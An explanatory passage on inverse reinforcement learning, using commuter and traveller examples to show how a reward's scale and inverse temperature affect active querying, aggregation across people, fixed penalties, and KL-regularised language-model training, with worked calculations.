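Active methods use the current posterior to decide which data to request next. The method in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, for example, selects which demonstrations to request. In Alice's case, an observer could ask which of the two policies she prefers. She would choose steering right, which would shrink the range to between 0 and 1.02 and reduce the worst-case error from 0.82 to 0.51.

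An observer who always asked about the most uncertain parameter would do badly on a ridge. After 200 choices, the traveller's $\log\beta$ has a posterior standard deviation of about 0.6, against 0.1 for her log ratio. The observer would therefore keep asking about $\beta$, though no further choice between minutes and pounds could reveal it. A better rule is to ask the question whose answer is most likely to change the decision. If the decision depends only on the ratio, the observer can leave the scale unknown.

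### When the scale changes the decision

Multiplying a reward by a positive number multiplies every policy's return by the same number, so the best policy doesn't change. A navigation app that plans for one commuter with one inferred reward can therefore use any scale. The scale matters when the app combines that reward with something else.

The scale matters, for example, when a council adds up the rewards of several people. Suppose it sets $\beta$ to 1 for two commuters and infers that a one-way system would raise the first commuter's reward by 3 units and lower the second's by 2. The total is +1, so the council goes ahead. But if the second commuter chooses only half as consistently as the first, with a $\beta$ of 0.5, the same choices imply a loss of 4 on the first commuter's scale, and the total is −1.

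Converting both people's rewards into pounds removes the difference in noise, because each person's weight on money provides the unit. But it also assumes that a pound is worth the same to both. The council may not want to assume this if one is much poorer, and it can't learn how to compare their rewards from any record of their separate choices.

The choice of scale also matters when the app weighs a reward against a penalty of fixed size. Suppose the app subtracts 1.5 from the reward for any route past a school. If the commuter's inferred reward for that route is 1 higher than for the alternative, the app avoids the school. If the observer had chosen a scale twice as large, the difference would be 2, and the app would send her past it.

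The same problem occurs when a penalty keeps a policy close to its original behaviour, as in the language models that Bou and colleagues trained. Suppose a policy chooses between two actions, with a probability $p_0$ for the first before training and $p$ afterwards. If the first action's reward is higher by $\Delta$ and the penalty has weight $\tau$, training maximises

$$p\,\Delta - \tau\left[p\log\frac{p}{p_0} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-p_0}\right].$$

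Setting the derivative with respect to $p$ to zero gives

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\, e^{\Delta/\tau}.$$

If two actions start at even odds and the penalty weight is 1, a reward gap of 1 gives odds of 2.7 to 1, so the policy chooses the better action 73 per cent of the time. Doubling the gap to 2 leaves the ranking of the actions unchanged but raises the odds to 7.4 to 1, or 88 per cent. Doubling the penalty weight as well would bring the odds back to 2.7 to 1.

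The observer can accurately predict the traveller's choices, and how noisy they will be, without knowing the inverse temperature $\beta$ or the reward scale separately, because the predictions depend only on their product. But the weights and $\beta$ must come from the same convention for setting the scale. When reward is measured in minutes, the traveller's weights are 1 and 5 and her $\beta$ is about 0.2. A program that uses these weights but sets $\beta$ to 1 will predict that she takes the £1 offer 99 per cent of the time, instead of 73 per cent.
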